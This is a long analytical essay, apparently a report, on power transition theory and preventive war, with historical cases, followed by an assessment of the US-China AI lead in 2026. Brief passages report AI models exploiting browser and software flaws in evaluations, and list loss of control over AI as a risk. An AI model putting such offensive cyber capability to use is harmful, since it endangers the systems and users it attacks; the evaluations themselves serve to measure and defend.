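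Ma and Kang attribute the long periods of stability to a shared understanding of how countries ranked. China was much larger than Korea, Vietnam or Japan, and its neighbors mostly accepted its place at the top in return for being left to run their own affairs. This is good evidence against treating power transitions as a universal cause of war. It is weaker evidence against the other half of Organski's theory, because he expected peace when weaker states accept a large gap in power. East Asia had few transitions, so its history is better evidence of what a dominant state can hope for than of what happens when one loses its position.

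That peace also depended as much on China's neighbors accepting its dominance as on China's size. The Ming dynasty annexed Vietnam in 1407, when China was far stronger, but Vietnamese resistance forced the Ming army out 20 years later.

### How Britain gave way to the United States

The clearest peaceful transition was between Britain and the United States. In their 2000 restatement of the theory, Ronald Tammen and colleagues date it to between 1875 and 1880, when they have the American economy passing Britain's, while Krasner's figures put that point before 1860. By 1914 the American economy was more than twice the size of Britain's, and the two countries had not fought each other since 1815.

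Britain and the United States had come close to war. In 1861, during the American Civil War, a US warship stopped the British mail steamer *Trent* and seized two envoys of the rebel Confederacy. Britain sent some 11,000 troops to Canada before President Lincoln let the envoys go. In 1895 President Cleveland demanded that Britain submit its border dispute with Venezuela to arbitration, and told Congress that the United States would otherwise set the border itself and enforce it. Britain agreed to arbitration, and in 1899 the judges awarded Britain most of the disputed land.

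After that, Britain gave way repeatedly. In 1901 it agreed that the United States could build and control a canal across Central America alone. In 1903 the British judge on a tribunal about Alaska's border sided with the Americans against Canada. Over the next few years the Royal Navy withdrew most of its ships from the Caribbean and stopped treating the US Navy as a fleet it had to match.

Power transition theorists say the peace held because the United States was satisfied with the existing order and wanted only a bigger part in it. Tammen and colleagues suggest that it shared Britain's institutional heritage, stayed out of European politics and offered British investors a profitable market. Levy finds this explanation plausible, and concludes that the case counts against Allison's simpler argument but not against Organski's, which predicts war only if the challenger is dissatisfied.

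But before the outcome was known, the United States would not have counted as satisfied by Organski's first two signs. It had no alliance with Britain and had taken no part in the settlement of 1815. It also kept high tariffs while Britain promoted free trade, and it wanted European powers to stop interfering in the Americas, where Britain held colonies. If the two countries had fought in 1896, a historian could have cited all of this as evidence that the United States was a dissatisfied challenger.

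Another explanation is that Britain had worse enemies. Chan points out that by the time of the Venezuelan crisis, Germany was the greater threat. That explains Britain's concessions after 1900 better than its conduct in 1895, because Germany began its big naval program only in 1898. In 1895 the larger naval worry was France and Russia, which had recently become allies. Either way, Britain had several possible enemies and good reason to turn one of them into a friend.

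Britain could make the concessions because of geography. It could give up its position in the Caribbean without exposing London to an American attack, but it could not let Germany dominate the coast across the Channel. Canada was also too exposed to defend, so a war with the United States would have put British territory at risk for very little gain.

Britain probably made concessions because it needed a friend and found American terms tolerable. A common language and culture surely made the concessions easier for British politicians to defend, and both countries were becoming more democratic. Many people treat these ties as the main cause, but Britons and Americans also shared a language in 1812, when they went to war, and in 1861, when they nearly did. By 1901, the United States had become much stronger and Britain had acquired more dangerous rivals. The United States was satisfied partly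 because Britain gave it most of what it asked for.

If so, the precedent is less reassuring for Washington than it first appears. Britain kept the peace by ceding leadership in its challenger's home region. The American equivalent would be to accept China as the leading power in East Asia, where US treaty allies would object. And neither the United States nor China currently fears a third great power more than it fears the other.

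### What this implies about a lead

According to power transition theory, a lead is safe while it is large and the main rival accepts the order that goes with it. The lead becomes dangerous when it shrinks and the rival does not accept that order. Both claims are about national power as a whole. A leader is clear of parity when it has more than 1.25 times its rival's power, and a 12-month lead in AI models does not show whether a country has reached that mark.

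Suppose AI does raise national power a great deal. A challenger starts at 85 percent of the leader's strength, and AI then makes the leader 40 percent stronger. The challenger falls to 61 percent, well outside the danger zone. Three years later it has the same technology and the same 40 percent gain, which returns it to 85 percent. The leader gains three years, but the challenger then approaches parity much faster than ordinary economic growth would allow. Organski thought fast approaches were riskier because neither side has time to adjust. To avoid this, the leader would have to keep renewing its advantage. He et al. doubt that any one state will soon monopolize a decisive offensive technology, because advanced technologies spread so quickly.

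The leader's conduct in those three years could matter more than the size of the gap. Rauch, a Frankfurt researcher who studies power transitions, warns that opposing a rising state that is not dissatisfied may "breed dangerous dissatisfaction in the first place". Chip controls could slow China's growth in power but also raise its dissatisfaction, weakening one of Organski's two conditions for war while strengthening the other. Nobody has measured dissatisfaction well enough to say which effect would be larger.

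In *Power transition in process*, Duan asks why dominant states so often fail to stop challengers from rising. One reason is that a rising state can hide its intentions and cooperate while it is weak. Another is what Duan calls the "fallacy of dominance", in which a leader's strength leads it to neglect the incentives and acceptance that keep other states on its side. A country 18 months ahead in AI could easily make this mistake, because for now it can get its way without other states' consent.

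Power transition theory does suggest a better way for such a country to use its time. While still well ahead, the country can offer the challenger a larger share in making the rules, similar to the bargain Ikenberry described among allies. For the United States, that might mean agreeing with China on limits for military AI, or on who can buy advanced chips and under what conditions. But a government that sees the lead itself as the source of safety has little reason to trade any of it away.

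## Why a state that is falling behind may attack first

A growing challenger would usually do better to wait, but a state that is losing ground has a reason to attack soon. Levy describes the reasoning behind this kind of attack, called a *preventive war*, as "better now than later", and treats the immediate dispute as less important than the underlying shift in power. The attacker could be a leader whose advantage is shrinking or a weaker state that sees itself falling further behind.

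### A promise that a rising state cannot make

War is wasteful, so there is nearly always some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would suffer losses worth 10 in the fighting. Each can expect 40 from war, so both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than 40. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why governments sometimes fail to reach such a settlement.

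Part of his answer is that governments hide what they know. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japanese leaders knew much better than Russian leaders how good the Japanese army had become. Japan's chief of staff thought it had an even chance of winning if it attacked immediately, while the tsar's advisers believed Japan would not dare to attack. Japan could not correct them because Russia had no reason to believe its claims about its strength, and explaining the war plan might have ruined it.

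The rest of Fearon's answer is mainly about the *commitment problem*. A state that is growing stronger cannot make a binding promise not to use its future strength. This can cause a war even if both governments know exactly how strong each is and will become.

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Each year for ten years, two states divide a prize worth 1. The rising state offers a division, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. The declining state has a 50 percent chance of winning a war this year and a 30 percent chance in any later year. The winner gets the prize in every remaining year, and fighting subtracts 1 from the declining state's total gains.

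If the declining state attacks now, it has a 50 percent chance of winning ten prizes, so war is worth 5 minus the 1 it loses by fighting, or 4. If it accepts peace, it can get at most the whole prize this year, worth 1. From next year, it would have only a 30 percent chance of winning the remaining nine prizes, so war would be worth 1.7 after the same loss, and the rising state will offer no more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most 2.7, which is less than 4, so the declining state attacks.

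Fighting leaves both states worse off than a deal could. If the rising state would also lose 1 in a war, it too can expect only 4 from fighting. A deal that gave the declining state 4.5 over the ten years and the rising state 5.5 would be better for both. But the rising state could break the deal next year and push its rival down to 1.7, and no court can enforce the deal.

With T years, and a chance of winning of p1 now and p2 later, the declining state attacks if:

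T × p1 − (T − 1) × p2 > 1

In the example, the left side is 5 − 2.7, or 2.3. The cost of war does not appear because, up to a point, it cancels out. A costlier war makes attacking now less attractive, but it also weakens the declining state's later threats, so the rising state can offer it less. The two effects stop cancelling out once war costs more than 2.7, because the declining state then has no believable threat in later years and the rising state cannot offer less than zero.

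| Cost of war to the declining state | Value of attacking now | Most that peace can be worth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.7 | Attack |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Attack |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Either |
| 6 | −1 | 1 | Peace |

If war costs 6, the declining state keeps the peace but may get nothing for it. Even an offer of zero is better than losing 1 in a war, so peace is worth between 0 and 1 to that state. A high cost of war therefore deters an attack but does not protect the weaker state's share.

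The danger also depends on how long the two states will live with the new balance. If only three years remained, war would be worth 0.5 and peace up to 1, so the declining state would not attack. A slower decline also reduces the danger. Suppose the chance of winning fell from 50 to 30 percent in nine equal yearly steps. War now would still be worth 4, but peace would be worth up to 4.3, because the declining state would be almost as strong next year as it is today.

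Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argues that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting. In Powell's model, war destroys a fraction of everything at stake. When both states are patient, a state that expects its chance of winning to drop by 20 percentage points will attack if war would destroy less than a sixth of what is at stake.

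As in Kim and Morrow's argument about bargaining, parity has no special importance here. A challenger could slowly overtake the leader without a war, and a leader could provoke a war by suddenly extending its lead.

Fearon also points out that a declining state may have reason to attack even if it does not fear being attacked, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. He writes that if Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia in 1990, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained great leverage over the United States because the country relied on oil. A state that is pulling ahead therefore cannot reassure its rival just by promising not to attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* extends this problem to a state on the verge of superintelligent AI.

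### Limiting new strength, or hiding it

A rising state that cannot promise to behave well could still give up some of its future strength. European governments once had a custom of "compensation", under which a state that gained territory was supposed to let its rivals gain some too. Chadefaux found, in a model where both sides know everything relevant, that shifts in power never lead to war if states can bargain over the sources of their power. His examples of such bargains include demilitarized zones and abandoned arms programs. In the model, war happens only when this bargaining is impossible or too damaging, perhaps because of domestic politics or a third country.

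The United States and China have an economic version of this problem. Liu and Wen (2021) argue in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* that a rising state can sometimes avoid a preventive trade war by keeping its trade barriers, because a smaller market is less worth fighting over. They think China's barriers prevented such a war until China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. Once most of the barriers were gone, the United States had more to gain from a trade war, which it started in 2018. Seventeen years is a long delay, and the loss of American factory jobs may explain the trade war better. The idea is still useful because preventive action can take the form of tariffs or export controls as well as military attack.

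Bargaining is harder when the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. At Munich in 1938, Czechoslovakia's allies let Germany take the border region that contained most of the Czechoslovak fortifications, and less than six months later Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands with hardly any resistance. Fearon showed that such concessions need not cause a war if each adds only a little to the other side's strength, because the stronger state can take what it wants in small steps. Powell later found that war becomes certain only if a single concession adds a lot. If war would destroy 20 percent of what is at stake, the concession would have to raise the other side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points. Most pieces of territory would not raise it that much, though a decisive weapon could.

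Secrecy can also lead a state to attack first. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments that governments choose to make rather than from economic growth. If a rival can see the investment, it can threaten to attack before the weapon is ready, and the threat is usually enough to stop the program. If the rival cannot see it, the government may be tempted to build the weapon in secret and reveal it when it is too late to object. The rival knows this, so it may attack on suspicion alone.

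Suppose a state would lose 2 units by launching a preventive strike and 10 by failing to stop a secret program. A strike is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the program exists is above 20 percent, so as many as four strikes in five could hit a country that had no program. If better weapons cut the loss from a strike to 1, a strike would be worthwhile at any chance above 10 percent. Making preventive strikes easier can therefore lead to more attacks on innocent countries.

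The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 fits this account well. UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had found no active weapons program, but American officials argued that Iraq was hiding one. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991. Saddam Hussein had some reason to leave doubt about whether he had such weapons, since he also wanted to deter Iran. Israel's preventive strike on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 had also made such programs harder to see, because Iraq then moved its nuclear work into secret facilities.

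Debs and Monteiro disagree with power transition theory about where power comes from. Organski thought a state gains strength through development at home. If it instead gains strength through a weapons program, other states can stop the program by threat or attack, and the risk of war depends on how well they can observe it. In that case, inspections would do more for peace than keeping one state well ahead.

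### Declining leaders and stalled risers

In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), the political scientist Dale Copeland argued that major wars are caused mainly by states in decline. In his account, the state that starts such a war usually has the strongest armed forces, and it attacks once its leaders believe that a deep decline is coming and that they cannot reverse it. The most dangerous case is a state with stronger armed forces than its rival but a smaller population, territory and economic base, because it can win now but its rival has more room to grow.

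Copeland also thought the number of great powers mattered. When there are several, a state that starts a major war may have to fight most of them, so only a state with a clear military advantage will risk it. When there are two, a state has only one opponent to beat, so it might attack even if it is slightly behind.

This nearly reverses Organski's theory, in which the attacker is a dissatisfied challenger near parity. Copeland's attacker is typically the leading military power, which attacks while it is still ahead and may have been content with the existing order. If Copeland is right, a large lead is safe only as long as the leader expects to keep it. He would consider it dangerous for a government to believe that its advantage will last two years and never return, even if its rival has done nothing hostile.

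Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, is more worried about states that were catching up and then stall. In *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023), he calls them the most dangerous kind of country of the past 150 years. Years of fast growth give such a state a strong military, high ambitions and nervous neighbors. When growth slows, its leaders see limited time to get what they want. A state that is still booming can wait, while one in steep decline often has to cut back.

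Beckley's *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* identifies nearly a dozen great powers that had grown by at least 3.5 percent a year for a decade and whose average growth then fell by at least half over the next decade. None of them accepted slower growth quietly. After a series of depressions in the late nineteenth century, the United States raised tariffs, built a large navy and took Puerto Rico and the Philippines from Spain. Russia responded to its slowdown around 1900 by sending 170,000 troops into Korea and Manchuria. Japan responded much more mildly after its boom ended in the 1970s, relying on loans, foreign investment and a stronger military to protect its trade.

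Beckley attributes the difference to two conditions. A stalled state can recover through trade if foreign markets are open, but it is more tempted to use force if they are closing. It is also more aggressive if the government owns or controls much of the economy, because the firms that want protection and foreign markets then have influence over policy. All five state-dominated economies in his study that faced closing markets used military coercion or conquest: imperial Russia, imperial Japan, Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and present-day Russia.

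Like Copeland, Beckley rejects the idea that war requires a power transition. He argues that great powers have often fought because they realized they would *not* overtake the leader. If he is right, an American policy that stopped China from catching up would remove the danger Organski described but might give China this other motive for war.

His evidence for this is weaker than his summary suggests. He counts both Japanese foreign investment and Russian invasions as expansion, which helps explain why every case qualifies. He also needs a comparison with great powers whose growth did not slow, because they expand too. The United States took about half of Mexico's territory in 1848 while it was growing quickly, and Prussia fought three wars between 1864 and 1871 during an industrial boom. Without that comparison, his cases show that stalled powers are often aggressive, but not that they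 are more aggressive than rising ones.

In *The Dangers of Peak China* (2023), Beckley applies the theory to China, whose growth rate fell by more than half during the 2010s. He links the slowdown to the military build-up on islands in the South China Sea and the ramming of other countries' ships, and calls the 2020s "a moment of maximum danger". A review in Responsible Statecraft (2022) of *Danger Zone*, which Beckley wrote with Hal Brands, welcomed the book's attention to China's slowdown but disputed its forecast that the next decade would resemble the years before 1914 and 1941. Beckley later told Tufts Now (2026) that a world without surging powers might be less contentious, though it could go either way.

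### Germany in 1914

In the preventive-war version of power transition theory, Germany in 1914 was a military leader that feared falling behind Russia, whereas the usual version treats it as a challenger catching up with Britain. Russia had more than twice Germany's population, was building railways toward the German border with French loans, and approved a plan in 1914 to enlarge its peacetime army by about 40 percent by 1917. German war plans depended on defeating France before the slow Russian army was ready, so better Russian railways threatened those plans. In the spring of 1914, Helmuth von Moltke, the German chief of staff, reportedly told the foreign minister that Germany should fight a preventive war while it still had a chance of winning.

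Fearon argues that Russia's growth could alarm Berlin even if Russia had no plan to attack. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, threatening to break up Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint to prevent a war, but everyone could see that it would have little reason to keep the promise once it was stronger.

Even so, Fearon doubts that fear of decline caused the war by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would let Austria crush Serbia. When Russian officials warned that Russia would not, the German foreign minister, who expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg," discounted the warning because Russia would have made the same threat if it were bluffing. In Fearon's view, fear of decline made Germany willing to run a high risk of war, and misjudgment about what Russia and Britain would do then led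 to war.

Copeland goes further and argues that German leaders wanted a major war in July 1914 and steered the crisis toward it. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg pretended to accept British proposals for mediation so that Germany would not look like the aggressor. That is consistent with Copeland's account, but a chancellor who was betting that Russia would back down would also have wanted German socialists and British voters on his side in case it did not. There is strong evidence that German leaders worried about decline, but the evidence that they had already chosen a continental war is much more disputed.

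### Japan in 1941

Japan attacked a country whose economy was about five times as large as its own, so the Pacific war does not fit a theory about parity. It fits the commitment-problem model better. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japanese assets, which cut off most of Japan's oil. Japan had enough oil in reserve for roughly two years. The United States had begun a huge naval building program in 1940. Japanese planners expected their fleet to shrink from about 70 percent the size of the American fleet in 1941 to about 30 percent in 1944.

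In the model, a state can rationally attack even if it will probably lose. Suppose its chance of winning is 30 percent now and 10 percent later, with the same ten years and a war cost of 1. War is worth 2 and peace is worth at most 1, so the state attacks. Many Japanese leaders doubted that they could win a long war, but they expected their chances to be worse in a year.

The model explains less well why Japan and the United States could not make a deal. Japan's decline had a specific cause, and the United States offered to resume trade if Japan gave up its conquests in China and Indochina. Japanese leaders feared that they would remain dependent on American oil and face new demands later, which is the commitment problem. But the army had also fought in China for four years and would not accept that it had done so for nothing. Powell shows that a faction in power may prefer war to a settlement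 that is better for the country, if the settlement is more likely to remove the faction from power. This describes the Japanese government in 1941 at least as well as a calculation about naval strength does.

Beckley's theory fits Japan's earlier expansion better than Pearl Harbor. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, in the middle of a slump, but its economy then grew quickly for most of the 1930s. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) lists Japan and Germany in the Second World War as weak but rising states, and the models of Fearon and Powell predict that such states will keep the peace. Japan was rising in 1941 if one looks at its economy since 1931, but declining if one looks at its expected naval strength in 1944. Nearly every state is declining by some measure, so a claim that decline caused a war is convincing only if leaders at the time were worried about that particular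 decline.

American policy also contributed to the decline. Washington meant the embargo to restrain Japan, but it instead put pressure on Japanese leaders to act before their country weakened further.

### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its leaders knew this would not last. Preventive-war theory implies that they should have considered attacking the Soviet Union, and some Americans did propose it. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built the bomb, wrote in 1946 that a truly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it could become a threat. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of the technology. President Truman rejected preventive war, and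 a major policy review in 1950 rejected it again on moral and practical grounds.

The United States had good practical reasons not to attack the Soviet Union while it alone had the bomb, because its chance of an easy victory was smaller than the word "monopoly" suggests. It had only 9 bombs in mid-1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. A military study in May 1949 estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent but would not by itself make the country surrender. Soviet troops could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe.

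The United States also kept its overall lead after losing its nuclear monopoly. Its economy was several times the size of the Soviet one, and its leaders expected to have more and better bombs for years after the first Soviet test. They also thought that test was further away than it was. In July 1949 the CIA judged mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one that August. If American leaders had known the date, they might have felt more pressure to attack.

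The nuclear monopoly gave the United States surprisingly little influence. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, helped communists take over Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and blockaded West Berlin that June. The United States broke the blockade with cargo planes. The bomb may have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but there is little evidence that Stalin was planning one. He reacted to the American advantage by speeding up his own nuclear program and acting as if the bomb did not frighten him.

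Copeland instead argues that Truman took a harder line toward Moscow from 1945 because he feared that the Soviet Union would grow stronger, so decline led to a cold war instead of a hot one. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because an alliance or an aid program can then count as evidence for a theory about how major wars begin.

The American nuclear monopoly after 1945 is the closest historical precedent for an AI monopoly, and it is more encouraging about the risk of war than about the leverage a monopoly provides. The United States chose not to use its temporary monopoly for conquest, and the Soviet Union neither attacked nor gave in. But the American decision rested partly on the bomb's early limits and partly on President Truman's beliefs. The question of using force came up again in 1963 and 1964, when American officials considered attacking China's nuclear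 facilities and sounded out Moscow about joint action. President Johnson decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

### The Soviet decline of the 1980s

Soviet economic growth slowed from more than 5 percent a year in the 1950s to about 2 percent in the early 1980s, while military spending took a far larger share of national income than in the United States. The Soviet Union was the second of only two great powers, had enormous armed forces and was falling behind in electronics, which was a dangerous combination by Copeland's reasoning.

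The Soviet record at first gave some support to that view. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began a worldwide search for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. When NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in November 1983, some Soviet aircraft in East Germany and Poland went on alert. Historians still disagree about how close this came to war.

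From 1985, however, Mikhail Gorbachev responded to the decline by cutting Soviet commitments. He signed a treaty with the United States in 1987 that eliminated a whole class of missiles, withdrew Soviet troops from Afghanistan by February 1989 and let communist governments in Eastern Europe fall later that year. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991 without having attacked the United States.

Nuclear weapons are the simplest explanation for why the Soviet Union did not attack as it declined. In the model, they push the cost of war far above 4, so even a bad peace is better. They also make decline less frightening, because a state that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack does not have to fear conquest, however poor it becomes. But they do not explain why Gorbachev gave up the empire, which he could have kept for longer at great expense, as his predecessors had. Scholars disagree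 about whether economic pressure or his own beliefs did more to change the policy.

Gorbachev also had a tolerable alternative to fighting. He expected better relations to bring trade, credit and lower military spending, and he thought a reformed Soviet Union could recover. Japanese leaders in 1941 saw no comparable alternative. A declining state's choice therefore depends partly on what its rival will let it keep. Power transition theorists make this point about the challenger but seldom about the declining state.

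### How often decline leads to war

Famous wars are a poor guide to how often declining states attack, because states that decline peacefully attract less attention. In *Graceful Decline?* (2011), Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent examined 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in the economic rankings. In at least 11 of them, and perhaps as many as 15, the state cut back its military spending and foreign commitments. This suggests that declining states typically retrench, as the Soviet Union did under Gorbachev, rather than attack, as Japan did.

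MacDonald and Parent selected different cases from Beckley, which may explain why their findings seem to contradict his. A state's growth can slow sharply without a loss of rank, as China's did in the 2010s, while Britain lost rank even though it was growing at its usual pace. States with long experience at the top may also have more commitments that they can safely drop.

Preventive war is hard to study statistically because leaders act on the power they expect states to have, and nobody records those expectations. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson built a model to forecast each state's future power and compared the forecasts with the wars that followed. The more a state's expected chance of winning a future war rose, the more likely another state was to start a war against it. This is better evidence than a list of cases because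 it includes pairs of states that stayed at peace. It does not establish that leaders expected the shifts in power that the model forecast, or that they attacked because of them.

War can also remain unlikely even when an expected shift in power raises the risk. If two hostile states have a 1 in 1,000 chance of going to war in an ordinary year and the expected shift triples it, the chance is still only 3 in 1,000. For two nuclear powers, even that small risk could matter more than any other consideration, because a single war would destroy so much.

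Most of the declines that MacDonald and Parent studied also happened through ordinary economic growth, which gave governments years to adjust. In the commitment-problem model, a fall in power that is harmless when spread over nine years leads to war when it happens in one year. The atomic bomb is the nearest historical example of such a sudden change, but the United States took years to build enough bombs to alter what it could do in a war.

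## How a lead in AI becomes a lead in national power

How much an American lead in AI would shift national power depends partly on the size of the lead, and analysts disagree about how large it is.

### The lead in late 2026

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into one index of AI capability. On that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind.

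In July, China seemed to close the gap when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat the best American models at front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that the lead was six to 12 months. A week later, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 was far behind at cyberattacks, a skill that matters more to armed forces. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 tried to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks and never gained full control of the target, while the strongest American models gained it in about 20 of the 41.

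By December the gap had probably widened again. In *Why Have American Models Pulled Ahead Again?*, the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) cites an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that gave the best American model 65 and the best Chinese one 47. The firm had changed its tests in late October, adding harder reasoning and more real software work. On the old version, the Chinese model had ranked fourth. Qi thinks the new tests are closer to what now matters, which is whether a model can work alone on a long task. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the gap could be up to nine months.

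Other reports make the gap look tiny. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) puts it at 2.7 percent, and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent. These percentages depend on the scale of the test. On a chess-style rating where the top models score around 1,500, a gap of 2.7 percent is about 40 points, so users would prefer the better model in about 56 percent of direct comparisons. That difference is small in a chat, but it is a poor guide to whether a model can break into a network. A reasonable estimate of the gap is seven to nine months for general ability and longer for cyberattack.

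The American lead is bigger and clearer in computing power than in models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. They also report that the capacity added each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the total grows at a similar rate, this sevenfold gap amounts to a little over two years of growth. Chinese companies make up part of the difference with efficient engineering and by learning from American models.

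Chinese chipmakers will not close that gap soon. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, as its Chinese rival Huawei, and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By these estimates, Huawei's output of computing power is about half a percent of Nvidia's. By 2028 the memory gap will shrink to 11-fold while the gap in computing power per gigabyte will grow to ninefold, which would bring Huawei to about 1 percent. Washington could narrow the gap faster than Huawei can by allowing chip sales to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

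China has the advantage in energy and manufacturing. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, which partly makes up for its weaker chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) reports that one of China's largest AI data centers uses about 2.1 kilowatts to do the work of one H100, an older Nvidia chip. Servers built with H100s use about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. China also accounts for almost 30 percent of world manufacturing, compared with about 17 percent for the United States. In 2024 Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots, while American factories installed about 34,000.

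Adoption is harder to compare. China's official internet registry counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, more than a third of the population. Microsoft, working largely from data on its own products, estimated that about 15 percent of working-age people in China used it, compared with 26 percent in the United States. China is clearly ahead in robots, but nobody has good evidence on which country uses AI better in its offices.

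### From better models to more power

*An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026), a preprint on the American Political Science Association's site, argues that AI affects all three parts of the theory's formula for power (population, output per person and political capacity). It says analysts should therefore study how AI changes the growth of each part instead of treating it as one more weapon. The argument is conceptual and includes no estimates.

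*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists five ways AGI could shift power between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over what people read and believe, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI itself, and political upheaval. A country can lose power through several of these, and loss of control would hurt whoever built the system. CNAS also stresses that AGI adds to a state's power only if it can do valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and it may not always be able to.

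Economic growth is the broadest route. In a simulation of the years to 2045, RAND, an American research organization, found that AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to annual economic growth. If the United States and China both eventually gained that much, but the United States started nine months earlier, its economy would be about 3 percent larger relative to China's than it would otherwise have been. A three-year head start would be worth about 12 percent. These gains are useful but small compared with the differences in power that Organski studied. A lead in models also gives a head start in growth only if companies use the models.

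AI could also make population matter less. *National Power After AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, compares AI's gradual replacement of human mental work with the Industrial Revolution, which made coal, iron and factories central to national strength. China has four times as many people as the United States, but its workforce is shrinking. If AI agents do much of the work, a country's effective workforce depends partly on how many agents it can run. With seven times China's computing power and equally efficient models, the United States could run seven times as many agents. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued for this reason that total computing power was the more important American advantage. It also expected China to match American models that year, but China did not, according to Epoch AI's index.

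Faster research could turn a lead in AI into a lead in everything that depends on science, including AI itself. According to Qi, METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. METR thinks the main cause is probably Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though the estimate is uncertain. At that speed, seven months of progress equals about 13 months at the old pace, so a Chinese lab could stay seven months behind and still face a growing gap in what the models can do.

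Military capability is the fastest route, at least in cyberspace, because an intelligence agency can use a hacking model without waiting for factories or offices to change. But the advantage may not last long. *The Epoch Brief* describes an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model analyzed security fixes that the developers had published but users had not yet received. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

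Weapons have also mattered less in the long run than the economies behind them. OpenAI makes this point in a paper on international security, with examples such as the marine chronometer, a clock built for merchant shipping. The clock let captains work out their longitude, so European navies could reach countries that had once been safe from them.

The United States is weakest in political capacity, a government's ability to use the country's resources. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that Washington spent about $3.3 billion on nondefense AI research in fiscal year 2025, while private American AI investment exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Companies own the best models, so the government has to buy, tax or commandeer what it wants from them. AI could also reduce political capacity. If it raised output per person by 20 percent, but unemployment and unrest cut political capacity by 10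 percent, national power would rise by only 8 percent. China faces the same danger, since its government has more control over its companies but also worries more about unrest.

### The case that the best adopter wins

According to JPMorganChase, the United States is betting that the best AI models will bring a lasting strategic advantage, while China is betting that wide use of AI, especially in factories and machines, will matter more. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has written the main historical argument about which kind of advantage determines how great powers rank.

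In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that a country's economic power depends on how well it spreads a general-purpose technology, one that many industries can use, through its whole economy (also explained in *The Next Phase Of Power Transitions*, 2025). This takes decades and requires many competent engineers more than a few brilliant ones. Ding rejects the common view that a state rises by inventing a technology first and dominating the industry that grows up around it. He tests his argument on three industrial revolutions.

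- **Britain, about 1780 to 1840.** France had the more eminent scientists and the better engineering schools. Britain had far more mechanics who could build iron machines and adapt them to one trade after another.
- **The United States, about 1870 to 1914.** Germany led in chemistry and made most of the world's synthetic dyes. The United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories, and its colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers.
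- **Japan, about 1960 to 2000.** Japan overtook the United States in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to become the leading economy. It never did. Ding's explanation is that computers spread more widely through American industry, helped by a much larger supply of software engineers.

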